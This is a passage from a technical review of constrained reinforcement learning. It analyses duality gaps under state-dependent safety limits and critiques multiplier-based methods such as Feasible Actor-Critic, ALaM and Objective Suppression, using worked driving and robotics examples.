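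Positive duality gaps also occur in other extensions of the CMDP. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain transition probabilities and a limit that must hold in the worst case. This gap shrinks to zero when the uncertainty disappears.

### What strong duality would need

Paternain and colleagues derived the zero duality gap from Slater's condition and the fact that the best reward is a concave function of the limit. With a separate limit for each state, the best reward is a function of all the limits, and strong duality needs that function to be concave too. It is not concave in the variant above. The best reward is 0.5 when the limit at A is 0, and 5 when the limit is 0.15. Concavity would require at least 3.5 at a limit of 0.1, two thirds of the way from 0 to 0.15, but the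 best reward there is 3.33.

The gap closes if the policy can remember where the episode began. Such a policy can go on from A two thirds of the time and be safe afterwards, yet always be risky after starting in C. It earns 3.83, which is also the dual value for policies with this memory. If the state includes the starting point, a limit on each starting state is another average limit, and Paternain and colleagues' theorem covers any finite number of those.

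The same idea works for later states if the policy can depend on the whole path so far. The limit then requires the expected cost incurred after a path to be at most ε times the probability of that path, and both sides are linear in the occupancy measure over paths. The pair limit becomes linear in the same way once each path includes its next action. Zhou and colleagues produce this kind of constraint when they multiply by the visit frequency. But the number of paths grows exponentially with episode length, so the linear programme soon becomes too large to solve.

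Some limits need much less memory. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) limit the probability of ever leaving a safe set. They add one variable to the state that records whether the system has stayed inside the set so far, and another that equals 1 only when the system first leaves. The expected sum of the second variable is the probability of ever leaving, so the limit becomes an ordinary limit on expected cumulative cost. A third variable keeps track of the discounting. They prove strong duality for this version with a single multiplier.

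Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar limit over T steps without extending the state. They show that the gap is at most λ̂ × δ × T/(T + 1), rather than zero, where δ is the permitted probability of leaving the safe set and λ̂ is the multiplier of a stricter problem with an average limit. A smaller δ tightens the bound unless λ̂ grows enough to offset it.

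An infinite number of constraints is not itself the obstacle. *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) allows a continuum of limits, for example one for every point in a region that a communication network must serve. Each is an average limit with its own cost function, so all of them are linear in the same occupancy measure, unlike state limits.

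They first solve such a problem with a few constraints, then add the constraint that the solution violates most and solve again. An extended version, *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds an algorithm that can use neural networks. In *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues object that this algorithm draws its final policy at random from the training history, so its guarantee covers only an average. Their method adds a constraint when the violation exceeds a tolerance. It also uses complementary slackness to keep each subproblem small, by deleting constraints whose multipliers have fallen to zero. They prove that the method stops after finitely many rounds, under assumptions about the solutions of the subproblems.

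A state limit would be harder to treat this way even if it were linear. The 2022 bound on the number of rounds grows with the reciprocal of the tolerance raised to the power m, where m is the number of coordinates that identify a constraint. For a location on a map, m is 2, but for a state limit it would be the number of coordinates in the state. If the state had 20 coordinates, halving the tolerance would multiply the bound by about a million.

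A convex set of occupancy measures is sufficient for strong duality but not necessary. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) considers only deterministic policies, whose occupancy measures do not form a convex set. It still proves a zero duality gap, assuming that no single state has positive probability, because the attainable combinations of total reward and total cost form a convex set. A similar proof for state limits would need a convex set of attainable combinations of J_R and the values of V_C at all states, but this set is not convex in the variant with A, B and C.

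Zhang and colleagues assume that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and prove that the multipliers of their augmented Lagrangian method then converge. They explain that the occupancy-measure argument is difficult to extend to state limits. Their assumption about reward and cost is strong, and it fails even in the original A, B, C example, where the product gr makes the reward (g + gr + r)/2 non-concave.

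### Step limits, and limits of zero

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for strong duality when the expected cost is limited at each time step and each step has its own multiplier. The main requirement is that every policy that meets the limit on total discounted cost also meets the limit at every step. The problem with step limits then permits the same policies as the problem with a total limit, so the result of Paternain and colleagues also applies, and all the multipliers can take the same value.

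The corresponding condition for state limits would be that every policy that meets the average limit also meets the limit in every state. Always driving fast is a counterexample, because it meets the average limit but not the limit on ice. The condition therefore holds only in problems where the state limits add nothing to the average limit, and a UCMDP is of interest only when the condition fails.

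Li and colleagues propose two ways to satisfy their condition. One is to restrict the policies, but they acknowledge that the strong duality result covers only unrestricted random policies. The other is *clipping*, which replaces every negative cost with zero. The total can then be zero only if the cost is zero at every step. Clipping also makes the limit stricter, because safe moments can no longer offset unsafe ones.

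With clipping, no policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails. Li and colleagues instead assume that the set of permitted policies has a non-empty relative interior, which is true even of a set with a single point. But their proof relies on a theorem by Paternain and colleagues that requires Slater's condition.

In a finite task, linear-programming theory supplies the missing step. When the limit is zero, the average limit and the state limit coincide, so the problem is an ordinary CMDP with no duality gap, and one multiplier is enough. If no crash risk is acceptable in the driving example, a multiplier of 200 for both kinds of road makes driving slowly optimal everywhere. Li and colleagues' first experiment is consistent with this. On a grid of 30 cells, where unsafe cells had a cost of 1, the gap fell to zero as the multiplier adjusted.

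Continuous tasks, such as the pendulum and the running robot in their other experiments, lack this guarantee. Suppose a driver chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, which earns v and has a crash risk of v². If the limit on crash risk is zero, the only permitted speed is 0. For a multiplier λ of at least 1/2, the speed that maximises v − λv² is 1/(2λ), which is never zero. At λ = 50, the driver still goes at 0.01. The dual value, 1/(4λ), approaches the correct value, 0, as λ grows, but no finite multiplier reaches it.

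A small positive limit fixes this, but it makes the multipliers large. With a limit of ε, the best speed is √ε and the multiplier is 1/(2√ε), which is 5 for ε = 0.01 and 50 for ε = 0.0001. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives a version of the earlier bound for several limits. If each limit has a margin of φ, the optimal multipliers add up to at most 1/φ. Staying still has a margin of ε, so the bound is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, and it no longer applies at ε = 0.

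For state limits, the same policy would need that margin in every state. The bound also applies to the multipliers before rescaling, which divides each one by the probability of its state and can make the multipliers for rare states much larger.

### Can a state limit allow more reward?

Ma and colleagues state in Theorem 9 that the best reward under a state limit is at least as high as under an average limit. Their Theorem 8 implies that it is at most as high when every starting state is feasible and ε is the same, because any policy that meets the state limit then also meets the average limit. In that case, both theorems can hold only if the two best rewards are equal.

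Theorem 9 assumes that the set of starting states is convex, that reward is concave and cost convex in the state and policy jointly, and that Slater's condition holds for each state. The two separate road conditions in the driving example do not form a convex set, so the rewards of 0.92 and 1 do not by themselves refute the theorem.

A small change makes the example meet all of these conditions. Suppose the slipperiness s of the roads is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The driver chooses one speed v between 0 and 1 for all roads, earns a reward of v, and has a crash risk of (v + s)/100. The reward and the risk are linear, so each is both concave and convex. The limit is 0.015, and a speed of 0 keeps the risk at least 0.005 below it on every road. Under the average limit, the driver can go at full speed, because the average risk is (1 + 0.5)/100 = 0.015. Under the state limit, the driver can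 go no faster than 0.5, because the risk on the most slippery road would otherwise exceed 0.015. The state limit therefore halves the reward, which contradicts Theorem 9.

The mistake is in Lemma 10, which Ma and colleagues use to prove the theorem. According to the lemma, if a function f(x, y) is convex in x and y together, its minimum over y is concave in x, but that minimum is convex. For example, the minimum of x² + y² over y is x², which is convex.

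The proof applies the lemma twice, and the second application fails for the slippery roads. It requires the best permitted reward on the average road to be no higher than the average of the best permitted rewards on all roads. For slipperiness s, the highest permitted speed is the smaller of 1 and 1.5 − s. This is 1 on the average road, where s = 0.5, which is higher than the average over all roads, 0.875.

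Duality also gives the correct direction without the lemma. A single multiplier is the special case of a multiplier for every state in which all the values are equal, so minimising over the larger set can only lower the upper bound on reward or leave it unchanged. The extra flexibility of separate multipliers gives a tighter bound for a more restrictive problem, not the better policies that Ma and colleagues suggest.

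A state limit can allow more reward than an average limit when some starting states are infeasible. Suppose the system can start in either of the two regions in Haviv's example. Nothing can reduce the time spent in bad states in one region, so the state limit leaves that region out and lets the system earn $20 per step in the other. The average limit includes both regions and restricts the system to $10 per step there.

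## Learning the multipliers with a neural network

A table can hold one multiplier for a dry road and one for an icy road, but it cannot hold the infinitely many multipliers that continuous positions and speeds require. A multiplier network instead computes λ(s) from the state, even for states not seen in training. Feasible Actor-Critic, which Ma and colleagues compared with single-multiplier methods in Safety Gym, uses such a network.

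### How Feasible Actor-Critic trains

The algorithm trains five networks. Two estimate Q_R, one is the safety critic for Q_C, one is the policy and one returns λ(s). Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy and store each state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. Draw a batch of 256 stored steps and update the critics.
3. After every second critic update, or every fourth in Safety Gym, update the policy.
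4. After every sixth critic update, or every twelfth in Safety Gym, update the multiplier network.

The policy update reduces the average of

α log π(a | s) − Q_R(s, a) + λ(s) × (Q_C(s, a) − ε)

over the stored states, with new actions drawn from the current policy. The term α log π(a | s) favours random behaviour so that the policy keeps exploring, and α sets its weight. Because the loss averages Q_C over the policy's actions, it enforces a state limit, not a pair limit.

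The multiplier update moves the network's parameters in the direction (Q_C(s, a) − ε) × ∇λ(s), which raises λ(s) wherever the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

Ma and colleagues found that simply alternating the two updates converged poorly. With the delays above, the policy changes three times for every change in the multipliers. They also did not update the multiplier network until the estimated cost was close to the limit.

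Like the gradient that Zhou and colleagues published for the UCMDP, the policy loss weights the risk in a state by that state's multiplier alone, although the risk also raises V_C in every earlier state that leads there. In the variant of the A, B, C example that has a duality gap, the risky action at B is within the limit there, so λ(B) is zero and the policy always takes that action. The reward is then at most 2.7, compared with 3.33 for the best policy, which never takes the risky action at B.

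On the three walking tasks with a speed limit of 1.5, Feasible Actor-Critic averaged speeds of 1.46, 1.30 and 1.48 over five runs each. Its returns were 1%, 11% and 5% above those of the best baseline, which broke the speed limit in two of the tasks. All three differences are smaller than the standard deviation of the baseline's returns across runs.

### Reading the multipliers as a map of safety

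Complementary slackness gives the multipliers a second use. In an infeasible state Q_C stays above ε whatever the policy does, so every update raises the multiplier and it never settles. Ma and colleagues therefore read the network's output as follows:

| Multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Zero | The state is inside the feasible region |
| Positive and finite | The state is on the edge of the feasible region |
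| Growing without bound | The state is infeasible |

They argue that the safety critic cannot replace this map. If V_C is above the limit, the state may be infeasible, or the policy may not have learned to handle it yet.

Training stops after finitely many updates, so in practice "without bound" has to mean above some finite threshold. Ma and colleagues chose 2 for Safety Gym. They reasoned that, at the best policy, the reward gradient with respect to the policy's parameters balances the cost gradient multiplied by λ, so the ratio of the gradients' sizes shows how large a finite multiplier should be. Their threshold was the average size of the reward gradient divided by the average size of the cost gradient.

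An average ratio can mislabel individual states. In the ambulance version of the driving example, going fast earns 20 on ice and 1 on a dry road. The average reward gradient is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 and the average cost gradient is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095, so the threshold would be about 305. The correct multiplier on ice is 400, which is above the threshold, so the rule would label icy roads infeasible even though the driver can meet the limit there by slowing down.

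Training can also miss a rare infeasible state, because the state's multiplier rises only when training samples that state or a similar one, and may still be below the threshold when training ends. Some versions also need a cut-off for counting a multiplier as zero. In SafeRL-Kit's version, for example, the network's last layer is a softplus function, whose output is always positive.

Ma and colleagues illustrated the map with one episode from each Safety Gym task. In Point-Button, the multiplier exceeded 2 when moving blocks were close, and the robot turned away and waited. After a block moved away, the multiplier dropped to a finite value and the robot steered around the fixed obstacles. Near the goal, the multiplier fell to zero and the robot went straight ahead. This is how the map should behave, but nobody had independently worked out which of those states were infeasible. Ma and colleagues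 could have checked the map properly on the braking car, whose feasible region has a formula, but they used the car only to test an average limit.

### Why training oscillates

Ma and colleagues listed oscillation among their method's remaining problems. Part of it would occur even without a neural network, because a multiplier is a running total of past violations. It is therefore highest when a falling cost gets back to the limit and lowest when a rising cost passes it again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as *integral control*, in which a controller responds only to accumulated error. In a simulated robot task, they observed the quarter-cycle lag typical of such controllers when badly tuned.

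Their analysis, which builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988, also explains why the swings can persist. Let x be a policy parameter, f(x) the negative of the reward and g(x) the violation. If x follows the gradient of the Lagrangian and λ rises at the rate αg, then

x″ + (f″ + λg″) x′ + α g g′ = 0,

where x′ and x″ are the speed and acceleration of x during training, and the primes on f and g are derivatives with respect to x. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with f″ + λg″ as the friction. On the icy road, reward and risk are both linear in the chance q of driving fast. Their second derivatives are zero, so there is no friction and q keeps swinging around its correct value of 0.2.

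The industrial-control technique that Stooke and colleagues use, described earlier, damps the oscillation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that some oscillation remains, and that another technique from control engineering reduced safety violations by up to 74%.

A network makes the swings worse because all states share its parameters. Suppose the multiplier network is λ(s) = w₀ + w₁s, with s = 0 on a dry road and s = 1 on ice. After a violation on ice, a gradient step raises both weights equally. If each rises by 1, the multiplier rises by 2 on ice and by 1 on the dry road, where there was no violation. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, describe the same effect in larger networks, which over-penalise safe regions close to hazards.

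They also identify forgetting as a problem. Once the policy avoids a hazard, fewer of the training states come from near it. Updates for other states can then erase the high multiplier at the hazard, which weakens the penalty that kept the policy away.

In SafeRL-Kit, Zhang and colleagues found that single-multiplier methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate and that Feasible Actor-Critic was especially sensitive to it. They recommend a much lower rate for the multiplier than for the policy, and used one 30 times lower. In the original Feasible Actor-Critic, the multiplier network's initial rate was higher than the policy's (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 3 × 10⁻⁵), so only the delay slowed its learning.

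They also tried an *exact penalty*, which needs no learned multipliers. It subtracts κ × max(Q_C − ε, 0) from the reward estimate, with the same constant κ in every state. One constant can serve all states because the penalty is zero wherever the limit holds. On an icy trip with κ = 30, the driver's objective is q − 30 × max(0.05q − 0.01, 0), which is highest at q = 0.2. An ordinary multiplier of 30 would stop the driver from ever going fast.

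The theorem behind the method requires κ to be at least the largest optimal multiplier, which is not known in advance. With κ = 5, the exact penalty had a success rate of 73% and a cost of 4.29 per episode in MetaDrive, both higher than Feasible Actor-Critic's. In the speed-limit task, it had a higher reward and a lower cost than Feasible Actor-Critic.

### A quadratic penalty and a regression target

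The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) keeps the learned multipliers but changes how the policy and the multipliers respond to a violation. Zhang and colleagues use F(s) to denote a function that is at most zero exactly when the policy stays safe from state s onwards. Here F(s) = V_C(s) − ε, so a positive F(s) is a violation.

An ordinary Lagrangian charges the policy λ(s)F(s) in each state. ALaM adds a term proportional to the square of the violation. To avoid penalising states that are comfortably within the limit, the derivation adds a non-negative slack p(s), requires F(s) + p(s) = 0, and then chooses the best slack for each state. The resulting charge is

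[max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0)² − λ(s)²] / (2ρ),

where ρ is the *penalty factor*. For a small increase in F, this charge rises at the rate max(λ + ρF, 0), which is therefore the price that the policy currently faces. A new violation raises that price at once, before the multiplier network has changed at all.

After the policy update, the same expression becomes the target for the multiplier:

target = max(λ(s) + ρF(s), 0).

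For a worked update, take icy trips in the original driving example and set ρ = 500. The correct multiplier is 20, but suppose that λ is only 10. With an ordinary Lagrangian, driving fast earns 1 and costs the driver 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the driver always goes fast. With ALaM, the price rises with q, and the best q is where the extra reward equals the extra charge:

1 = 0.05 × (10 + 500F).

This gives F = 0.02, so the crash risk is 0.03 and q is 0.6. The target is 10 + 500 × 0.02 = 20.

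| Round | λ before | Chance of driving fast | F | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 |

In round 2 the ordinary Lagrangian would have the same value for every q. The squared term makes q = 0.2 the only best choice. Stooke and colleagues show that such a term adds friction proportional to the square of g′ to the spring equation. It also adds a term in g″ that can reduce the friction, but g″ is zero here.

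The speed of the correction depends on the size of ρ relative to the units of cost. With ρ = 5, the driver would still always go fast in round 1. F would be 0.04 and the target only 10.2, so the multiplier would need about 50 updates to reach 20.

ALaM then trains the network to reduce the average squared difference between λ(s) and target(s). In the network with two weights, suppose the multipliers are 0 on a dry road and 10 on ice, and the targets are 0 and 20. Raising both weights by 5 brings the ice multiplier to 20 but also raises the dry-road multiplier to 5. A single gradient-ascent step would leave this error, but ALaM takes further steps towards the same targets, which lower w₀ and raise w₁ until both multipliers are correct.

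This works only if the targets stay fixed for several steps. The loss Zhang and colleagues give for their practical algorithm computes the target from the current network. Except where the target is cut off at zero, recomputing it at every step would keep the gap between output and target at ρF, so each step would be ordinary gradient ascent with a different step size. Their derivation avoids this problem by using the multipliers from the previous round. The program takes five small steps towards the targets after every 200 policy updates.

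The last part of the method is a rising penalty factor. Where the multiplier is positive after an update, the target formula rearranges to

F = (new λ − old λ) / ρ,

so a larger ρ means a smaller violation for the same change in the multiplier. After each multiplier update, the program computes the root mean square of max(F, −λ/ρ) over a batch of states. If it exceeds 1/ρ, the program multiplies ρ by 1.01, up to a maximum of 5. The cap keeps the policy's gradients from becoming too large.

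### Tests on eight tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five random seeds and four million steps of experience per run. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged "ant". They had to reach goals, press buttons, circle inside a boundary or run below a speed limit.

There were seven baselines. Four shared ALaM's underlying learner, soft actor-critic, and enforced the limit with

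- a single multiplier;
- a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent, as in Feasible Actor-Critic;
- a single multiplier with the control method of Stooke and colleagues;
- a single multiplier with a quadratic penalty.

The others were feasible policy iteration and two methods that learn only from fresh experience, P3O and CRPO.

The plain single multiplier and the gradient-ascent network oscillated strongly. The control method and the single multiplier with a quadratic penalty were steadier but often had lower reward. P3O and CRPO had trouble meeting the limit even in the easier goal tasks. With each task's results rescaled to a common range, ALaM had the best combination of return and cost over the final tenth of training, but the rescaling makes it hard to tell how large its advantage was in any one task.

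The safety results are average costs per episode, so they cannot confirm that the limit holds in each state.

In an ablation, the researchers replaced the regression with gradient ascent and kept the quadratic penalty. Training oscillated more, and both return and safety were worse. They did not run the reverse test, with regression but no quadratic penalty, so the penalty's contribution is less clear.

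In maps of the learned multipliers at different robot speeds, ALaM's multipliers rose with speed around the obstacles, where a faster robot needs more room to brake, and fell with speed inside them. The gradient-ascent network gave almost uniformly high values at high speed. No finite multiplier is correct inside an obstacle, because a robot there already has a cost, so the state is infeasible and its multiplier would rise for ever. It makes sense that these multipliers were lower for faster robots, since the value reached by the end of training depends on the size of the violation, which is smaller for a robot that leaves quickly.

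### What the convergence proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge to an optimal set and that any policy the sequence settles on is optimal. The key step is that no update can move the multipliers further from an optimal set λ*:

‖new λ − λ*‖² ≤ ‖old λ − λ*‖² − ‖new λ − old λ‖².

The distance to λ* cannot fall below zero, so the changes must approach zero. The rest of the proof shows that the multipliers then satisfy the conditions for an optimum, including complementary slackness.

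The proof assumes that the reward is concave in the policy, that the cost is convex, that each policy update finds the exact optimum, and that the network fits every target exactly. The last two assumptions fail in practice, where each update takes five small gradient steps on a batch of 256 states. Assuming an exact fit also rules out errors spreading between neighbouring states, which is one of the two causes of oscillation that ALaM is meant to prevent. The theorem therefore supports the target formula, but not the use of a network to learn it.

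Another assumption is that F changes continuously with the policy. This can fail when costs are 0 or 1, as in the experiments, and there is no randomness, as in the proof's setting. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from an obstacle, just stops in time if it brakes at 5 m/s², but hits the obstacle if it brakes slightly less hard. Its collision cost then jumps from 0 to 1, so F is neither continuous nor convex in the braking force.

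The inequality also requires that an optimal set of multipliers exists. When the limit is zero, one may not exist, even if reward is concave and cost is convex. This happens in the earlier example of a driver who earns v for speed v and has a crash risk of v². With ρ = 5, ALaM's multiplier would be about 16 after 1,000 exact updates and about 155 after a million. The speed approaches zero, but the multiplier never converges.

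Zhang and colleagues analyse the case where the limit is zero, for which the usual choice of F is V_C. With this choice, λ + ρF is never below λ because V_C is never negative, so no multiplier can fall. A violation by the untrained policy in the first few minutes would raise the penalty for the rest of training. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a single multiplier that likewise can rise but not fall, and *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports that training with a Lagrangian is unstable under a zero limit.

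The experiments avoid this by allowing V_C up to 0.1, a tolerance Zhang and colleagues introduced to keep policies from becoming too cautious. F can then be as low as −0.1, so at ρ = 5 a target can be up to 0.5 below the current multiplier. Increases can be much larger. With γ = 0.99, a state from which every step is unsafe has a V_C of 100, and its target is about 500 above the current multiplier. If the network reached that target, it would need about 1,000 updates to come back down.

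### Robot arms and motorway driving

State-dependent multipliers have also been used outside the usual simulated benchmarks. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train real robot arms under the supervision of a person who can take over. People are reliable guides in some states, such as picking up an object, and less reliable in others, such as hanging a soft knot on a small hook. The method therefore limits how far the robot's action may be from the average human action in each state, with a tighter limit where people act consistently and a looser one where their actions vary.

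The multiplier λ(s) sets the balance between imitation and reward. The policy minimises

[−Q_R + λ(s) × (squared distance from the human action)] / (λ(s) + 1).

At λ = 0 all the weight is on reward, and at λ = 9 imitation has 90% of it. The division keeps a large multiplier from producing huge policy updates. For further stability, the multiplier network's learning rate is one hundredth of the other networks' rate. Both measures follow *State-Dependent Lagrange Multipliers for State-Wise Safety in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Seo and Choi, 2025), which reported that state-dependent multipliers satisfied constraints more effectively than a single multiplier.

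This problem is easier than one with a limit on V_C, because the distance depends only on the present action. The robot's later behaviour cannot change it, so the policy loss does not leave out any effect on earlier states.

The researchers tested the method on eight tasks. In cabinet opening, it reached about 90% success after 15 minutes of training, while two other reinforcement-learning methods took 10 to 20 minutes longer. In the knot task, it reached 100% after an hour, while a method based purely on imitation fell to 40% as it trained on more poor human corrections. During training, the average multiplier in cabinet opening rose above 1 and then settled near 0.3, so the robot relied on people early and on reward later.

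In one task, replacing the multiplier with a constant 0.5 gave equally fast early learning but worse results later, which shows the value of adjusting the balance over time. A comparison with a single learned multiplier for all states would have been needed to show that the balance should also differ between states.

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2023) applies the idea to motorway driving. A conventional planner repeatedly optimises the car's path over a short horizon. To run in real time, it considers only small changes to its previous plan, so it can miss a better option such as another lane. Fischer and colleagues trained a policy with a state-dependent multiplier to propose a fresh path, which the planner then refines. The policy's cost depends on the distance to other vehicles and the closing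 speed. They also interpreted the multipliers as Ma and colleagues did, again with their own threshold for "infinite".

| Share of 1,000 episodes with a collision or road exit | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Both together | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The combination was the safest of the three, but it still failed in more than a fifth of episodes in light traffic. Fischer and colleagues compared their learned policy only with one trained without constraints, so it is unclear whether a single multiplier would have done as well.

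A network is unnecessary when there are few enough constraints to store a multiplier for each. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate multiplier for each training example and a quadratic penalty like ALaM's. Training already computes each example's violation when it updates the model, so updating the multipliers requires no extra model runs. An error in one multiplier also does not spread to the others through shared parameters.

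## Objective Suppression: replacing learned multipliers with a formula

Zhou and colleagues considered a multiplier network for the UCMDP but decided against it because of the extra tuning and computation. Their method, *Objective Suppression*, instead uses a formula to set the balance between reward and risk in each state from the safety critic's current estimates.

### From a switch in hindsight to a formula

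The derivation starts with a rule for learning from a finished episode. If a risk event such as a collision happened after a given step, the update for that step should only reduce risk; otherwise, it should only increase reward. The rule comes from *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which used it to find varied strategies in games. That paper trained the policy for reward on episodes that differed enough from known strategies, and for novelty on the rest.

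A policy update makes an action more or less likely in proportion to a weight. Under the switching rule, this weight is Q_R(s, a) if no event follows the action and −w × Q_C(s, a) if one does, where the *risk weight* w is set by hand.

For the driver on an icy road, driving fast has a Q_R of 1 and a Q_C of 0.05. With w = 1,000, the weight is +1 on the 19 trips in 20 without a crash and −50 on the trip with one. The average is −1.55, while driving slowly has a weight of 0, so in the long run the driver learns to slow down. But any batch of trips without a crash pushes the driver toward driving fast.

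To reduce this noise, Zhou and colleagues replace the switch with its average. If p is the probability that an event follows, the weight becomes

(1 − p) × Q_R(s, a) − w × p × Q_C(s, a).

The program doesn't know p, so it uses the safety critic's estimate of Q_C in its place. There may also be several kinds of cost, numbered i, and the chance of avoiding all of them is harder to estimate. For this they use exp(−κ × total risk), where total risk is the sum of the Q_C estimates and κ controls how quickly reward loses influence. The final weight is

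exp(−κ × total risk) × Q_R(s, a) − Σ w_i × Q_C,i(s, a)², summed over the kinds of cost.

| Total risk | 1 − risk | exp(−κ × risk), κ = 1 | exp(−κ × risk), κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Both substitutions are rough. Q_C is a discounted count of events, so it understates the probability of a distant crash, and it can be well above 1 for a car that stays out of its lane for many steps. The exponential can also be far off when avoiding one danger causes another. If a robot hits an obstacle half the time and falls over in front of it the other half, its chance of avoiding both is zero, but the formula gives 0.37 with κ = 1. The chance of avoiding every risk can therefore be lower than the product of the separate chances, here 0.25, although Zhou and colleagues state that it is at least that product.

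They also criticised the switching rule because its risk weights need tuning. The final formula still has those weights, and adds κ.

*SCPO* (2023) uses a similar idea. It multiplies each reward by a safety critic's estimate, so that an action certain to break the constraint gets zero reward.

### The implied multiplier

Taking the exponential outside a bracket gives

exp(−κ × total risk) × [Q_R − Σ λ_i × Q_C,i], where λ_i = w_i × Q_C,i × exp(κ × total risk).

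If ε is small enough to ignore, the bracket has the same form as the policy gradient for the UCMDP dual, with λ_i as the multiplier. Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that Objective Suppression leads to a solution of the dual.

The implied multiplier varies usefully between states. In the ambulance version of the driving example, the multiplier has to be above 400 on ice and below 200 on a dry road. With κ = 1 and w = 10,000, the implied multiplier is about 526 on ice and 50 on a dry road, so one hand-set weight produces the right behaviour on both. This weight works on both roads because the penalty grows with the square of the risk, so ten times the risk brings a hundred times the penalty.

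### Does it solve the dual?

In the original driving example with κ = 1, the weight for driving fast on ice is exp(−0.05) − 0.0025w, which is negative only if w exceeds about 380. On a dry road, the threshold is about 39,800. Any w between these thresholds gives the best policy under a pair limit of 0.01, which is to drive fast on dry roads and never on ice.

But the formula does not contain the limit ε. With w = 1,000, the driver behaves the same whether the limit is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.06, although a limit of 0.001 would forbid speed everywhere and a limit of 0.06 would allow it on ice. The omission also matters near the limit. When Q_C equals ε, the dual's penalty λ × (Q_C − ε) is zero, while the formula's penalty is λ × Q_C.

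The implied multiplier also stays positive where the limit is slack, which violates complementary slackness. On dry roads it should be zero, but with w = 1,000 it is about 5. If driving fast there earned only 0.02, the penalty of 0.025 would outweigh the reward and the driver would slow down for no reason. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) reduce this problem in *CIMRL*, a related driving system, by dividing Q_R by an exponential of the risk only when the risk exceeds a threshold. They found this works better than always dividing, and it also makes the policy less sensitive to noise in the critic.

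Also, nothing pushes the implied multiplier towards its optimal value. If driving fast on ice earned 5, its weight with w = 1,000 would be about 4.76 − 2.5, which is positive, so the driver would speed on every icy trip, at five times the limit. The multiplier would stay at 53 however long training lasted. A learned multiplier would keep rising and stop the speeding once it passed 125.

Tuning w cannot always make up for this, as the earlier example with states A, B and C shows. Going on has a cost of 0.05, the risky action has a cost of 0.1, and each earns a reward of 1. The pair limit is again 0.1, and κ is 1.

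| Risk weight w | At A | At B | Average reward | Highest Q_C of an action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 76 | Go on | Risky | 1.5 | 0.15 (breaks the limit) |
| 77 to 90 | Stop | Risky | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 91 to 380 | Go on | Safe | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Above 381 | Stop | Safe | 0 | 0 |
| Best permitted policy | Go on | Risky half the time | 1.0 | 0.10 |

No value of w in the table gives the best permitted policy. The weight of the risky action at B is either positive or negative, so training makes the policy take that action always or never.

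Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that some finite penalty on failure always produces a policy that is both safe and optimal for the task, and that larger penalties do no harm. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. When the limit tolerates some risk, however, a larger penalty can do harm. For example, a w above 39,800 stops the driver from going fast even on dry roads.

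### Side effects of suppressing reward

The exponential in front of the bracket also affects the choice of action. Suppose w = 0, so the implied multiplier is zero. One action earns 1 with a risk of 0.05, and another earns 0.9 with no risk. The dual would rank the first higher, but with κ = 3 the formula reduces its value to 0.86 and ranks the second higher. Reward therefore counts for less as the estimated risk rises, even without a separate penalty. This is the part of the method's rationale that is correct, provided rewards are positive.

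When Q_R is negative, suppression raises the value of risky actions instead of lowering it. If two actions both have a Q_R of −10 and one has a risk of 1, κ = 1 raises that action's value to −3.7, so it looks better than the other unless w is above 6.3. Tasks that penalize every step of delay often have negative returns.

An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024), addressed an ordinary CMDP and did not mention the UCMDP or its dual. Its formula used advantages in place of Q_R and one of the two Q_C factors. An advantage is an action's value minus the policy's average value in that state.

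This substitution makes a difference on average because the suppression factor and the remaining factor of Q_C depend on the action. It would make none in an ordinary policy gradient. With κ = 1 and w = 1,000, a driver trained with the earlier formula learns to slow down on ice only if its initial probability of driving fast is below about 61%. Above that, it learns to speed on every icy trip. The experimental results are identical in the two versions, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

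### Recovery RL

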